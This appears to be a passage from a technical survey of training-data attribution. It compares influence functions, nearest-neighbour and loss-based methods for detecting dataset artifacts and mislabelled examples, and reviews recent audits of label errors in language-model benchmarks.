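With influential images, the median was 3 in every condition. Without a warning, people who saw these images were less willing than the control group to recommend the faulty model, but they were just as reluctant to recommend the normal one. The images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart. The only rating below the middle of the scale came from people who had a warning and saw the named concepts, and someone must already have included the cue among those concepts.

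These results may not carry over to text. Participants rated the model as a whole and did not have to name a cue, so someone could have noticed the cue and still considered the model good enough. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test influential images with the important regions marked, which would be the equivalent of TFA. No study has yet tested TFA with people who had no reason to suspect an artifact, which is when a new method would be most valuable.

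*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* suggests that influential examples contain more information than people extract from them. For each of three visual cues, its experiments used 100 image models that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. A separate classifier learned to predict from a model's explanations whether the model relied on the cue, and was tested on models it had not seen. With influential images as the explanations, its accuracy was 80 to 89% on one dataset and 68 to 87% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier did better than chance even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it.

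However, an investigator cannot use such a classifier to find an unknown cue, because training it requires many models known to rely on that cue. The result does make it less likely that lists of influential examples contain nothing to find, which is one possible explanation of the user studies. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* included no test with people, so its statement that people often cannot perceive this information is the researchers' own judgement.

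### What developers ask for

Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, asked practitioners what they would want from such tools. None of the ten people they interviewed had heard of tracing predictions to training data. Those who only used models had little interest in the training data, while developers saw faulty data as a main cause of errors. One developer proposed combining influential examples with highlighted features, which is the idea behind TFA.

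In a follow-up survey, 31 developers set up a mock debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. They could see between one and ten training examples for an error. They chose ten in 64% of cases and never chose fewer than three, and some may have wanted more than ten. They explained that a group of examples gives a better overview and lets them check their own hypothesis about the error. The survey did not measure whether anyone found the true cause.

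Nguyen and colleagues found that what developers wanted to do with the data depended on what they already believed had caused the error. For example, those who suspected too little variety in the training set wanted to add data. Someone who already has a theory can probably find some support for it among ten examples, so users need the final step of editing the input as much as researchers do.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface that combines the two kinds of explanation for language models. It shows a heatmap of the important words in a prompt, with a description written by another model, and retrieves the documents most similar to the prompt from the training data of the language model OLMo. The interface doesn't measure the influence of these documents, so they are only possible sources.

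Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, come closer to TFA. They train one copy of a model slightly towards a text it has generated and another copy slightly away from it, then compare the two copies' losses on each training text. A text's loss is an average over its tokens, so the same comparison can score single words in a training text. Their ranking uses the absolute difference, so it mixes texts that support the output with texts that oppose it, which someone looking for an artifact would want to keep apart. They evaluated the method on small GPT-2-style models by its effect on the models' predictions, and did not evaluate its usefulness to readers.

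### The need for inputs that expose the artifact

Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat of their approach is that it depends on a good validation set. A standard validation set usually comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same artifacts. If the ratings in reviews match the labels in both sets, a model that relies on ratings will classify those validation reviews correctly, and its errors will have other causes. In the tests with ratings, overlap and planted words, the researchers avoided this problem because they already knew the artifact and could choose test items that exposed it.

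They suggest that annotators could build challenging sets interactively, with feedback from the model. The SNLI dashboard by Chan and colleagues lets users do this. To avoid wrong labels, it starts only from hard items whose label at least 75% of annotators agree on. Once the user has thought of a possible cue, GPT-3 proposes new pairs of the same kind, and the user revises them until the model finds them difficult. A model trained on a dataset designed for robustness correctly labeled only about 30% of a small set of such pairs. Chan and colleagues wrote these pairs themselves, so it is unclear whether other people could do the same.

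Researchers can also search for cues without a special validation set. In Ravuru and Srivastava's system, the language model that proposes cues receives only training items, without their labels. Using 5,000 MNLI items, the system recovered three versions of lexical overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a pattern in hypothesis length, without anyone specifying them. This is weaker evidence than it would be on a new dataset, because the language model's training data probably included descriptions of these well-known artifacts.

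The system can also find only patterns that a short program can express. Ravuru and Srivastava say it cannot find cues that depend on meaning, such as topic and style. A person reading retrieved examples could in principle notice such a cue, but user studies so far have tested only planted words and visual cues.

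## Tests with planted label errors

Researchers can test methods for finding wrong labels more strictly than methods for finding artifacts, because they can plant the errors themselves. They take a dataset whose labels are mostly right, change a random share of them, usually 10 or 20%, and train a model on the result. A detection method then ranks the training items by how suspicious they look, or flags some of them. Since the researchers know which labels they changed, they can calculate precision (the share of flagged items whose labels they changed) and recall (the share of changed labels that the method flags). Recall is hard to measure with real annotation errors because nobody knows how many there are.

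Both neighbouring and influential examples can be used to find these errors. The first method treats a training item as suspect if its label differs from the model's prediction for a text close to it. The second ranks items by self-influence, the estimated rise in an item's loss if it were removed from the training set. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) traces nearest-neighbour detectors back to the 1970s. It groups both methods with those that look for a high training loss, since all assume that mislabelled items are harder for a trained model than correctly labelled ones.

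### Self-influence and spam email

The self-influence test goes back to Koh and Liang, who used 4,147 training emails from the Enron collection, each labelled as spam or not. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped labels they find. This worked better than checking the emails in order of training loss, highest first, or in random order. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flips.

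For logistic regression, we can work out why the two rankings differ. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to an email's label in the training set, and let *x* be the vector that represents its words. The gradient is *x* multiplied by 1 − *p*, apart from its sign, so the self-influence is

(1 − *p*)² × (*x* · *H*⁻¹*x*)

The training loss, −log *p*, depends only on *p*, so the rankings differ only because of the second factor. This factor is large when an email contains words whose weights the other emails do little to constrain. The model can partly fit a wrong label on such an email by adjusting the weights of its rare words, which lowers the loss.

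Suppose an ambiguous but correctly labelled email has *p* = 0.3 and a second factor of 1, while an email with a flipped label and many rare words has *p* = 0.5 and a second factor of 4. The ambiguous email has the higher loss (1.20 against 0.69), but the flipped email has the higher self-influence (1.00 against 0.49). The second factor also raises the self-influence of correctly labelled emails with unusual vocabulary, so its advantage over loss depends on how common those emails are.

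### Flipped SNLI labels and their neighbours

Rajani and colleagues took the other route with BERT. They had noticed that the neighbours of a text sometimes included mislabelled training items, and that this tended to happen when the neighbours' answer differed from the model's. To test the observation, they flipped 10% of the labels in their sample of 1,666 SNLI pairs and flagged items as follows:

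1. BERT predicts a label for an item in the validation set.
2. The method finds the single training item whose representation is closest to it.
3. If that training item's label differs from BERT's prediction, the training item is flagged.

The correct labels of the validation items play no part in this, so any unlabelled sentence pairs of the same kind would do.

Averaged over three runs, precision was 0.84 and recall 0.73, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.78. If these rates refer to distinct training items, they correspond to roughly the following counts:

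| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | 122 | 45 | 167 |
| Unchanged label | 23 | 1,476 | 1,499 |
| Total | 145 | 1,521 | 1,666 |

Someone cleaning this dataset could find almost three quarters of the flipped labels by reading only 145 pairs, fewer than one in eleven. Some of the 23 false alarms may be annotation errors that were already in the dataset, but they still count against the method in this test.

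The method can flag a training item only if it is the nearest neighbour of at least one validation item. SNLI's validation set has 9,842 items, about six for every training item in the sample, but some training items may be nearest to dozens of them and others to none. The method may therefore have been unable to flag some of the 45 flips it missed. In the full SNLI training set, training items outnumber validation items by more than 50 to one, so the method could not flag most of them without a large amount of extra text.

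A large validation set also gives every correctly labelled training item more chances to be flagged by mistake. BERT reached only about 76% accuracy on SNLI's test set when trained on this sample without flipped labels, so it would get well over 2,000 validation items wrong. Yet these errors produced few false alarms, probably because an item's nearest neighbours usually share its predicted label even when the prediction is wrong.

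### Why the loss baseline did so badly

As a baseline, Rajani and colleagues ranked the training items by their loss. A person using this ranking would have had to check about 65% of the data, or 1,083 items, to find as many flipped labels as the neighbour method did, compared with 73% if they checked items in random order. About 11% of the items checked by loss would have had a flipped label, compared with 10% of the whole sample, so the ranking was barely better than chance.

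The likely reason is memorisation. After enough passes over 1,666 pairs, a model of BERT's size can fit the flipped labels as well as the correct ones. The losses are then all close to zero, and their order mostly reflects small differences unrelated to label errors.

A fairer baseline would measure the loss before the model has memorised the labels. George and colleagues describe several methods that do this. One sums the margin, which is how much higher the model scores the given label than the others, over the whole of training, so that an item the model learned late gets a low total. Another trains several models on different parts of the data and scores each item with models that were not trained on it. The first adds almost no computation, while the second requires several training runs. The neighbour method also used 9,842 additional texts that the loss ranking did not. The comparison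 therefore shows that the final training loss is a poor guide, but not that neighbours are better than loss-based methods in general.

The two results are also hard to reconcile. BERT's classifier computes its prediction from the same vector that the neighbour search uses, so if a validation item and a flipped training item have almost identical vectors, BERT must give them almost identical predictions. If its prediction for the validation item disagrees with the flipped label, its prediction for the training item should disagree too, and the training item's loss should be high. If BERT had memorised the flipped labels, the nearest neighbours must often have been far enough apart to lie on different sides of the boundary between two labels.

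Memorisation is also a problem for self-influence, because the gradient shrinks with 1 − *p* and self-influence shrinks with (1 − *p*)². TracIn can avoid this by including checkpoints from early in training, but only if someone saved them. Normalisation helped to find artifacts but does not help here, because relative influence and the gradient cosine compare the directions of two gradients. The cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1, so every training item would get the same score.

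### Choosing and combining layers in larger models

Researchers often save computation by using the gradients of only some layers. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested which layers are best for finding flipped labels. They used four models (RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B) and eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding benchmarks that includes MNLI. For each task, they took up to 4,500 training items and flipped 20% of the labels. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

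Their scores estimate each training item's average influence on 500 validation items, so this is not a self-influence test. They removed the 30% of items that appeared least helpful (1,350 of 4,500), retrained the model and measured its accuracy. A random selection of that size would contain about 270 of the 900 flipped labels, and a perfect one would contain them all.

*First is Better than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) had argued that the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model, are the best layer for computing influence scores. The argument is based on the cancellation effect, which occurs when training examples pull a weight strongly in opposite directions. The weight hardly changes, but the individual gradients are still large and contribute heavily to the influence scores. The paper measures cancellation in a layer by dividing the summed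 lengths of the individual gradients by the length of the layer's total change. A value of 1 means no cancellation, and embeddings tend to have low values.

Vitel and Chhabra found almost no relation between this ratio and how well a layer worked. Its correlation with accuracy after filtering ranged from −0.3 to 0.3. In Llama, the classification head (the last layer) had an average ratio of 3.1, close to the embeddings' 2.9, yet it was the worst layer for all three influence methods they tried. They also argue mathematically that weights with strong cancellation can help, because a correctly labelled item and a similar item with a flipped label can be told apart by the opposite directions in which they pull a weight.

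With ordinary averaging, the early and middle attention layers usually worked best in the larger models, and the later ones in RoBERTa. But how the scores were combined mattered at least as much as the layer. A few validation items with large gradients can outweigh all the others in an average, so Vitel and Chhabra used voting instead. For each layer, every validation item that the model classifies correctly gives the most votes to the training item that appears least helpful, one vote fewer to the next, and so on down to zero.

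The table gives the accuracy of Mistral 7B on three of the tasks, with TracIn applied at a single checkpoint. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 it classifies sentiment. Each figure is the best test accuracy during retraining, averaged over ten runs.

| Items removed (30% of the training data) | QNLI | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9% | 80.8% | 73.2% |
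| Classification head, averaged | 71.0% | 74.1% | 68.6% |
| First eight layers, averaged | 80.4% | 82.0% | 75.7% |
| Classification head, votes | 83.8% | 90.3% | 79.3% |
| First eight layers, votes | 83.5% | 89.2% | 78.5% |
| All flipped items and some random others | 87.1% | 93.8% | 82.1% |

With averaging, filtering by the classification head was worse than removing items at random. With votes, the head did slightly better than the first eight layers on these tasks, so its apparent weakness came largely from the averaging. The first eight layers were still the safer choice overall, because with votes they beat random removal on all eight tasks, while the head fell below it on two. Voting does not always help. When Vitel and Chhabra compared gradients by cosine similarity across all layers, voting reduced Mistral's accuracy on SST-2 from 85.9% to 65.7%.

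Accuracy indirectly measures how many flipped labels a method found. With averaged scores, the two correlated at 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the model and method.

The results for Llama were much worse. Over all eight tasks, random removal did about as well as the best influence method, and on three tasks it beat every influence method. Many flipped items were at both ends of the ranking, so the methods ranked some wrong labels as especially helpful. This can happen when there are only two labels, because a flipped item pushes the model towards one label, which helps validation items with that label and harms the others. The item's average score then depends on which group has the larger gradients.

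Vitel and Chhabra suspect that Llama did badly because it has only 16 attention layers. In a further test, they used only one kind of LoRA matrix, in the two layers whose scores had identified the most flipped labels. Removing examples based on some of these scores, combined by voting, worked better than removing them at random. But choosing layers this way requires knowing which labels are wrong, so it would not be possible with an unfamiliar dataset.

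### AUC and precision when errors are rare

Other recent tests planted label errors in images rather than text. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, corrupted 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 photographs and ranked the images by self-influence. Their method learns how much weight to give each group of parameters, which is another way to address the problem of choosing layers. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled item ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across two image models and two influence methods, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 without the learned weights and from 0.61 to 0.84 with them.

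A method can score an AUC slightly above 0.5 without detecting anything the model learned. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 small images and computed the scores on untrained models with random parameters. Three of the four methods still scored above 0.5, and the fourth, representer points, was close to chance. A gradient depends on the image's label even in an untrained model, so an image labeled differently from similar images may already stand out.

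A high AUC can be misleading too, because AUC does not depend on how common the errors are. If a detector ranks 5% of the correctly labeled items above all the mislabeled ones and the other 95% below them, its AUC is 0.95 regardless of the number of errors.

- If 1,000 labels are wrong, 450 correct items come first. A person who reads the top 1,450 items finds every error, and 69% of the items read are wrong.
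- If 100 labels are wrong, 495 correct items come first. The person has to read 595 items to find every error, and only 17% of them are wrong. The first 495 contain no errors at all, and most people would have given up by then.

Precision depends on the error rate, so precision measured with 10% of labels flipped does not apply to a cleaner dataset. In Rajani and colleagues' test, the method flagged about 1.5% of the correctly labelled items. If that rate and the recall stayed the same but only 2% of the labels were wrong, the method would flag about 24 wrong labels and 25 correct ones, and precision would fall from 84% to about 49%. A test is therefore most useful if it reports precision for the number of items someone could realistically check, at an error rate close to that of the dataset they want to clean.

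### Errors that support one another

Random flips are probably easier to find than many real mistakes, because they affect clear and ambiguous items alike and most flipped items still have correctly labelled items around them. George and colleagues therefore used both random flips and wrong labels produced by hand-written labelling rules in their benchmark of detectors for text and tabular data. They ran every detector with the same features and underlying model, so that differences between models would not be mistaken for differences between detectors.

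A faulty rule makes the same mistake on many similar items. For example, a rule that labels every hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction would mislabel every entailment whose hypothesis contains the word. The nearest neighbours of these items would often have the same wrong label, and a model trained on them would learn to predict it, so there would be no disagreement to detect.

Self-influence has the same weakness. In the earlier example with the labels 0, 0, 0 and 4, the odd label had nine times the self-influence of the others. If a second label were also wrongly recorded as 4, the model would predict 2 for every item. All four items would then have the same self-influence, so no threshold could separate the wrong labels from the right ones.

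Rare but correct items also get high self-influence, which causes the opposite problem. George and colleagues point out that where the data contain only a few examples with different labels, it is impossible to tell from those examples alone whether one is mislabelled, lies near a boundary between classes, or belongs to a kind of input for which both labels are common.

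## Tests with real annotation errors

Annotators make mistakes for a reason, such as an unclear guideline or a misleading sentence, and the same reason often leads them to repeat a mistake. Errors that an experimenter plants at random have no such pattern. Most detectors do much worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

### Planted and natural errors in Natural Questions

Bejan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. Each query comes with a Wikipedia passage and a short answer, which is empty if the passage does not answer the query. They fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long inputs, on about 276,000 items and ranked them by self-influence.

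Bejan and colleagues planted errors by shuffling the answers of 10% of the items. With gradients from the last layers, 94% of these errors landed in the top 30% of the ranking, but only 29% in the top 20%. Someone reading from the top would therefore go through about 55,000 items, about 15% of them with planted errors, before reaching the next 28,000, where the share was about 65%. They suspect that the highest ranks already contained natural outliers that harm the model more than the planted errors do.

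The test on natural errors used 205 randomly chosen items that experts had checked when the dataset came out, and counted debatable answers as correct. None of the items with a wrong label was in the top 20% by self-influence. Most of the faulty items had low or medium self-influence, and those with an unsuitable passage were spread almost evenly over the lower 80%.

This sample contains few wrong labels. The experts judged about 16% of the dataset's annotations wrong, which would be about 33 items here, and some of those have a faulty passage rather than a wrong label. If 10 items had wrong labels and their ranks were random, there would be an 11% chance of finding none in the top 20%. With 20 items, the chance would be about 1%. Planted errors were also not much more common in the top 20% than expected by chance. The share of natural errors in the top 30% would be a better comparison, but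 Bejan and colleagues divided the ranking into fifths. High self-influence did not identify natural errors in their test, but the contrast with planted errors may be smaller than "94% against none" suggests.

The contrast probably arises because a shuffled answer belongs to a different question, so the model can only memorise it. An annotator's wrong answer probably comes from the passage being annotated, and a model might give it a high probability without memorising it.

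### Eighteen detectors on nine datasets

Klie and colleagues reimplemented 18 methods for finding annotation errors and tested them on nine English datasets. Four of these methods matter most here:

- Neighbour entropy retrieves the items closest to a given item and measures how mixed their labels are, giving closer neighbours more weight.
- Classifier uncertainty ranks items by how little probability a trained model gives to their label, which produces the same order as ranking by loss.
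- Data maps average the probability of the given label over all passes through the training data, so an item that the model learned late looks suspicious even if the model fits it in the end.
- Confident learning sets a threshold for each label, namely the average probability that the model gives to that label on items that carry it. If an item labelled entailment gets a probability for contradiction above the threshold for contradiction, the method counts it as a probable contradiction.

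Confident learning flags items without ranking them. For the methods that rank, Klie and colleagues report average precision. For each mislabeled item, they calculate the share of items ranked at or above it that are mislabeled, and then average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the error rate.

| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Wrong labels | Neighbour entropy | Classifier uncertainty | Data maps |
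|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (travel queries) | random changes | 4.8% | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| SST (film reviews) | random changes | 4.9% | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GUM (parts of speech) | random changes | 5.0% | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | annotation errors | 2.0% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news) | annotation errors | 4.8% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Slot filling, companies | annotation errors | 23.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
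| Slot filling, flights | annotation errors | 4.1% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Slot filling, currency | annotation errors | 7.8% | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Tweets (parts of speech) | annotators disagreed | 11.8% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Klie and colleagues summarise each method by the harmonic mean of its scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Neighbour entropy has a harmonic mean of 0.12 and classifier uncertainty 0.41. Leitner Spotter, which trains more often on items that the model keeps getting wrong and treats these as suspect, has the highest of the ranking methods, 0.46. However, they tested it only on the three text classification datasets (ATIS, SST and IMDb), where neighbour entropy scores about 0.08.

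The IMDb and CoNLL-2003 results probably favour methods that rely on a classifier's predictions. Other researchers had found the IMDb errors by running confident learning and asking crowdworkers to check only the reviews it flagged. Sweeney (2021), in *Comparing Methods for Automatic Identification of Mislabeled Data*, reports that the workers confirmed 55% of these as errors. The CoNLL-2003 errors were found in much the same way, using an ensemble of 17 classifiers. If neighbour entropy gives a high rank to an error that those classifiers missed, the test counts it as a false alarm.

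Most of the classifier-based methods also need cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and judges each part with a model trained on the other nine. Klie and colleagues repeated the tests with a model trained on every item. The simplest method, which flags an item if the model predicts a different label, then found far fewer errors, with recall falling by 64 percentage points on IMDb and 82 on SST. This supports the idea that loss did so badly as a baseline in Rajani and colleagues' test because of memorisation.

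### Errors that a model learns as the rule

CoNLL-2003 was hard for every method in the table, and Klie and colleagues examined its errors by hand. Many were inconsistencies in how sports teams were labelled. For example, "Japan" is labelled as a location when it means the national football team, but "Fiorentina" is labelled as an organisation when it means the club. Of the 293 errors, 165 were each found by at most three of the 16 methods they tried on this dataset. About three quarters of these hard cases were inconsistencies, compared with half of the easy ones.

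If most teams named after places are labelled "location", a model trained on the dataset learns to label them that way, just as it would learn the mistakes of a faulty labelling rule. The few teams correctly labelled "organisation" are then the ones that look suspicious.

Neighbour entropy may have an advantage here because its representations do not depend on the labels. It can place similar mentions of teams next to one another and show that their labels are mixed. It found 44% of the inconsistencies of medium difficulty, while classifier uncertainty found 36%. The published percentages fit a group of 38 items, so the counts are probably 17 and 14. Two methods that only compare the labels given to the same string of words each found 63%. Among clear mistakes of medium difficulty, classifier uncertainty found 94% and neighbour entropy found 22%.

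Even neighbour entropy needs some correct labels among the neighbours. If every similar team has the same wrong label, the entropy is zero.

### Why neighbours did better on planted SNLI errors

Rajani and colleagues' neighbour method found 73% of the errors planted in SNLI, with 84% precision. The random noise in their test may have helped, but it cannot fully explain the result, because neighbour entropy also did badly on the three datasets in the table that have random errors.

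A more important difference is that Rajani and colleagues compared a training item's label with a prediction, whereas neighbour entropy ignores the item's own label. Suppose an item is labelled as a contradiction and its ten nearest neighbours are all labelled as entailment. Because the neighbours' labels all agree, neighbour entropy gives the item the lowest possible score, even though its own label differs from theirs. Prediction margin, another method in the study, has the same weakness. It uses the same classifiers as classifier uncertainty but measures only the gap in probability between the two most probable labels, whatever the given label is. Its harmonic mean is 0.08, against 0.41 for classifier uncertainty.

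The two studies also used different representations. Rajani and colleagues took theirs from a BERT fine-tuned on the task, which tends to place items with the same predicted label close together. Klie and colleagues used general-purpose encoders without fine-tuning. With these encoders, even a method that takes the given label into account, by measuring how far an item lies from the centre of all items with that label, failed, and its harmonic mean was also 0.08. Klie and colleagues attribute the poor results to the quality of the representations and to the tendency of distances in high-dimensional spaces to become nearly equal.

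They did not test a neighbour method that combines fine-tuned representations with the given label, so Rajani and colleagues' version might still work on real errors. But it would have trouble with mistakes that a model learns as a general pattern.

### Rival detectors on the labels of MNLI

Sweeney tested three rival methods (data maps, confident learning and an ensemble of classifiers) on the real labels of MNLI, using the predictions of RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT. Each method flagged about 20,000 training pairs, but only about half of the pairs were on all three lists. All three flagged neutral pairs about twice as often as pairs with either of the other labels.

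Sweeney then had one annotator relabel a subset without seeing the original labels. Data maps were the most accurate, followed by confident learning and then the ensemble. The figure of 20,000 is close to the 22,000 labels that five annotators might overturn if MNLI's training pairs were like its test pairs, but this may be a coincidence. The methods disagree about which pairs are wrong, and some flagged labels are correct.

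In earlier human checks, which Sweeney also reviews, precision depended heavily on the dataset. For data maps, 76% of a sample of flagged SNLI pairs were mislabelled. For confident learning, precision ranged from 15% to 89% across ten datasets of text, images and sound.

### Influence on a single name

When a model has learned a systematic annotation error, its predictions agree with the wrong labels, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. Influence functions can reveal it with a few correct examples from outside the training set. Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022) did this in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* on CoNLL-2003, where cities in the names of football clubs are often labelled "location" instead of "organisation".

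Ordinary influence functions treat a whole text as one example, but an article may contain dozens of names, each with its own label. Jain and colleagues therefore defined the influence of one stretch of labels on the prediction for another. It is the change in the loss on a chosen name in a test text if the model were retrained without the labels of a few words in a training text, but with the rest of that text intact. The influence formula approximates this change when it uses the gradients of the two stretches instead of those of the two whole texts. For a simple linear model, the estimates correlated at 0.89 with the changes measured by retraining. For their main model, the transformer BigBird, they used only the final layer, left out the Hessian and considered one word at a time.

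To count successes, they started from a corrected version of CoNLL-2003 and put the football error back into 20 of its 105 training documents about football. They also gave every name in 100 other documents a random label. They then ranked the training documents by their influence on ten correctly labelled football articles from the validation set. They treated a document as suspect if training on it raised the loss on those articles.

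Ranking by influence found the documents with the football error much faster than ranking by loss or gradient size. In this test, influence for whole texts worked almost as well as influence for single words. For the random errors, influence did slightly worse than the simpler rankings. It also had no clear advantage when Jain and colleagues used ten corrected examples to search for all the real errors in the original dataset. The method therefore works best for tracing a particular kind of mistake that someone has already noticed in the model's predictions.

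The finer version made a large difference in a second dataset, EBM-NLP, which contained real annotation errors. It consists of summaries of clinical trials in which annotators marked the treatments. Crowdworkers labelled the training set and sometimes included the dose, as in "25 mg base/kg", while medical professionals labelled the test set and left doses out. A model trained on the crowdworkers' labels therefore often marked doses as part of the treatment, which counted as a mistake on the test set.

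For each such mistake, Jain and colleagues checked whether the most helpful training example left out the dose and the most harmful one included it, since such a pair makes the inconsistency easy to see. Influence for single words produced such a pair in 98% of cases, compared with 35% for influence for whole texts. Nearest neighbours reached 88%, but only when the researchers looked for the closest word with the same label and the closest word with a different label. The least similar word could not stand in for the most harmful example, because it was never a dose.

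### Audits of current benchmarks

A benchmark can be corrected without influence scores, even when it has a training set. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala (2024), in *Annotation Errors and NER*, corrected about 10% of the sentences in OntoNotes 5.0, the largest English dataset for recognising names. They looked for unusual words and labels and read every example of four rare categories. Most corrections concerned where a name begins or ends, such as whether "the" is part of the name "the White House". They also found a passage of over 5,000 lines in which the labels were misaligned with the words.

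Many benchmarks for large language models have no training set, so there are no training labels to rank. The models learned the task from other data, which their developers often keep private. Most recent audits instead look for items where capable models' answers differ from the official label.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed badly written questions, such as one that mentions ten stalls and then "the twenty stalls". The table shows six of the benchmarks, and its last column gives the share of the models' apparent errors that disappeared after the revision.

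| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Relabelled | Model errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

Across the 14 text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions and relabelled only 26. Most of the faults were therefore in the questions themselves, and a search for wrong labels might miss them. The counts are a lower bound, because nobody read the questions on which every model agreed with the official answer.

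Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, made more systematic use of disagreement. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, describes the probability that a model with ability θ gives the official answer to a question as

*c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

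Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* sets how steep the curve is. The probability approaches *c* for very weak models and *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If the curve with *d* = 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong.

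Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong label. Simply counting disagreements among the ten strongest models reached 91.5%, so most of the signal comes from strong models and only a little from the statistics. The number of models probably matters too. A simpler version of item response theory was among the worst methods in Klie and colleagues' comparison. It used only four to seven models there, and they suspected it needed more. In Land and Bikel's tests, a similar version with 114 models reached an average precision of 0.64.

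Land and Bikel decided which labels were wrong by having GPT-5.4 combine the judgements of several strong models. The 95% therefore measures agreement among strong models, and a mistake they all share would not show up. Land and Bikel also read the flagged questions and found three main causes. Some labels came from a mechanical rule, for example one that marked a poor answer as correct because it had the required format. Others were errors copied from older benchmarks such as GSM8K, and some questions had no single best answer.

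They also found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' answers, gave the official answer on 78% of the questions flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the same faulty labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Its answers alone are not enough to tell which happened, but tracing its choices to influential training examples might help. The flagging itself did not need such examples.

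### An audit that uses neighbours

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used a form of neighbour influence to audit HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. For each pair of answers, they retrieved the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed one of these neighbours, with its label, to the language model Qwen3.5-9B as an example and measured how much the probability of the audited pair's original label changed. The method requires no retraining or gradients, but it measures the effect of an example in the prompt rather than the effect of training on it.

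Song and colleagues averaged the change over the neighbours, adjusted it for the typical change nearby, and flagged unusual values in both directions. A large drop means similar pairs point to a different choice. A large rise often means the model initially gave the label a very low probability. They flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs and compared each with the neighbour that contradicted it most. According to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31.5% of the flagged pairs had a wrong label, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen ones.

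This is a modest improvement on chance, and the error rate depends heavily on the judge. Gemini found 191 errors, including those in the neighbours. At least two of three language models confirmed 118 of these, and all three confirmed only 38. No people rechecked the labels. The neighbours added information in the training set, however, where filters that score each pair on its own missed more than 99% of the pairs that stood out because their neighbours lowered the label's probability.

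In a related test on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers, a method that relied only on distances and matching labels produced scores that had almost no correlation with how much an answer helped the model as an example. As in the comparison of 18 detectors, being close in a general-purpose representation was not enough.

### How corrections change scores

Correcting labels usually raises the scores of strong models, but part of the increase can come from how auditors choose which items to check. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined datasets for detecting false statements in summaries. Two language models agreed with each other but not with the human label on about 9% of the items. People judged these conflicts again, but not the items on which both models agreed with the label, and the accuracy of both models rose. Correcting a label that both models had disagreed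 with could only raise their scores, and any errors the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the dataset.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports an audit of images in which new labels turned 26% of one model's errors into correct answers but also 13% of its correct answers into errors. So the model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the confidence interval for the change included zero. The study's automatic judges also missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

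The models' ranking changes less than their scores. In the same study, the rankings before and after correction had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten language models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks with and without flawed questions. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, while removing questions that a model could answer through a shortcut did not change the order.

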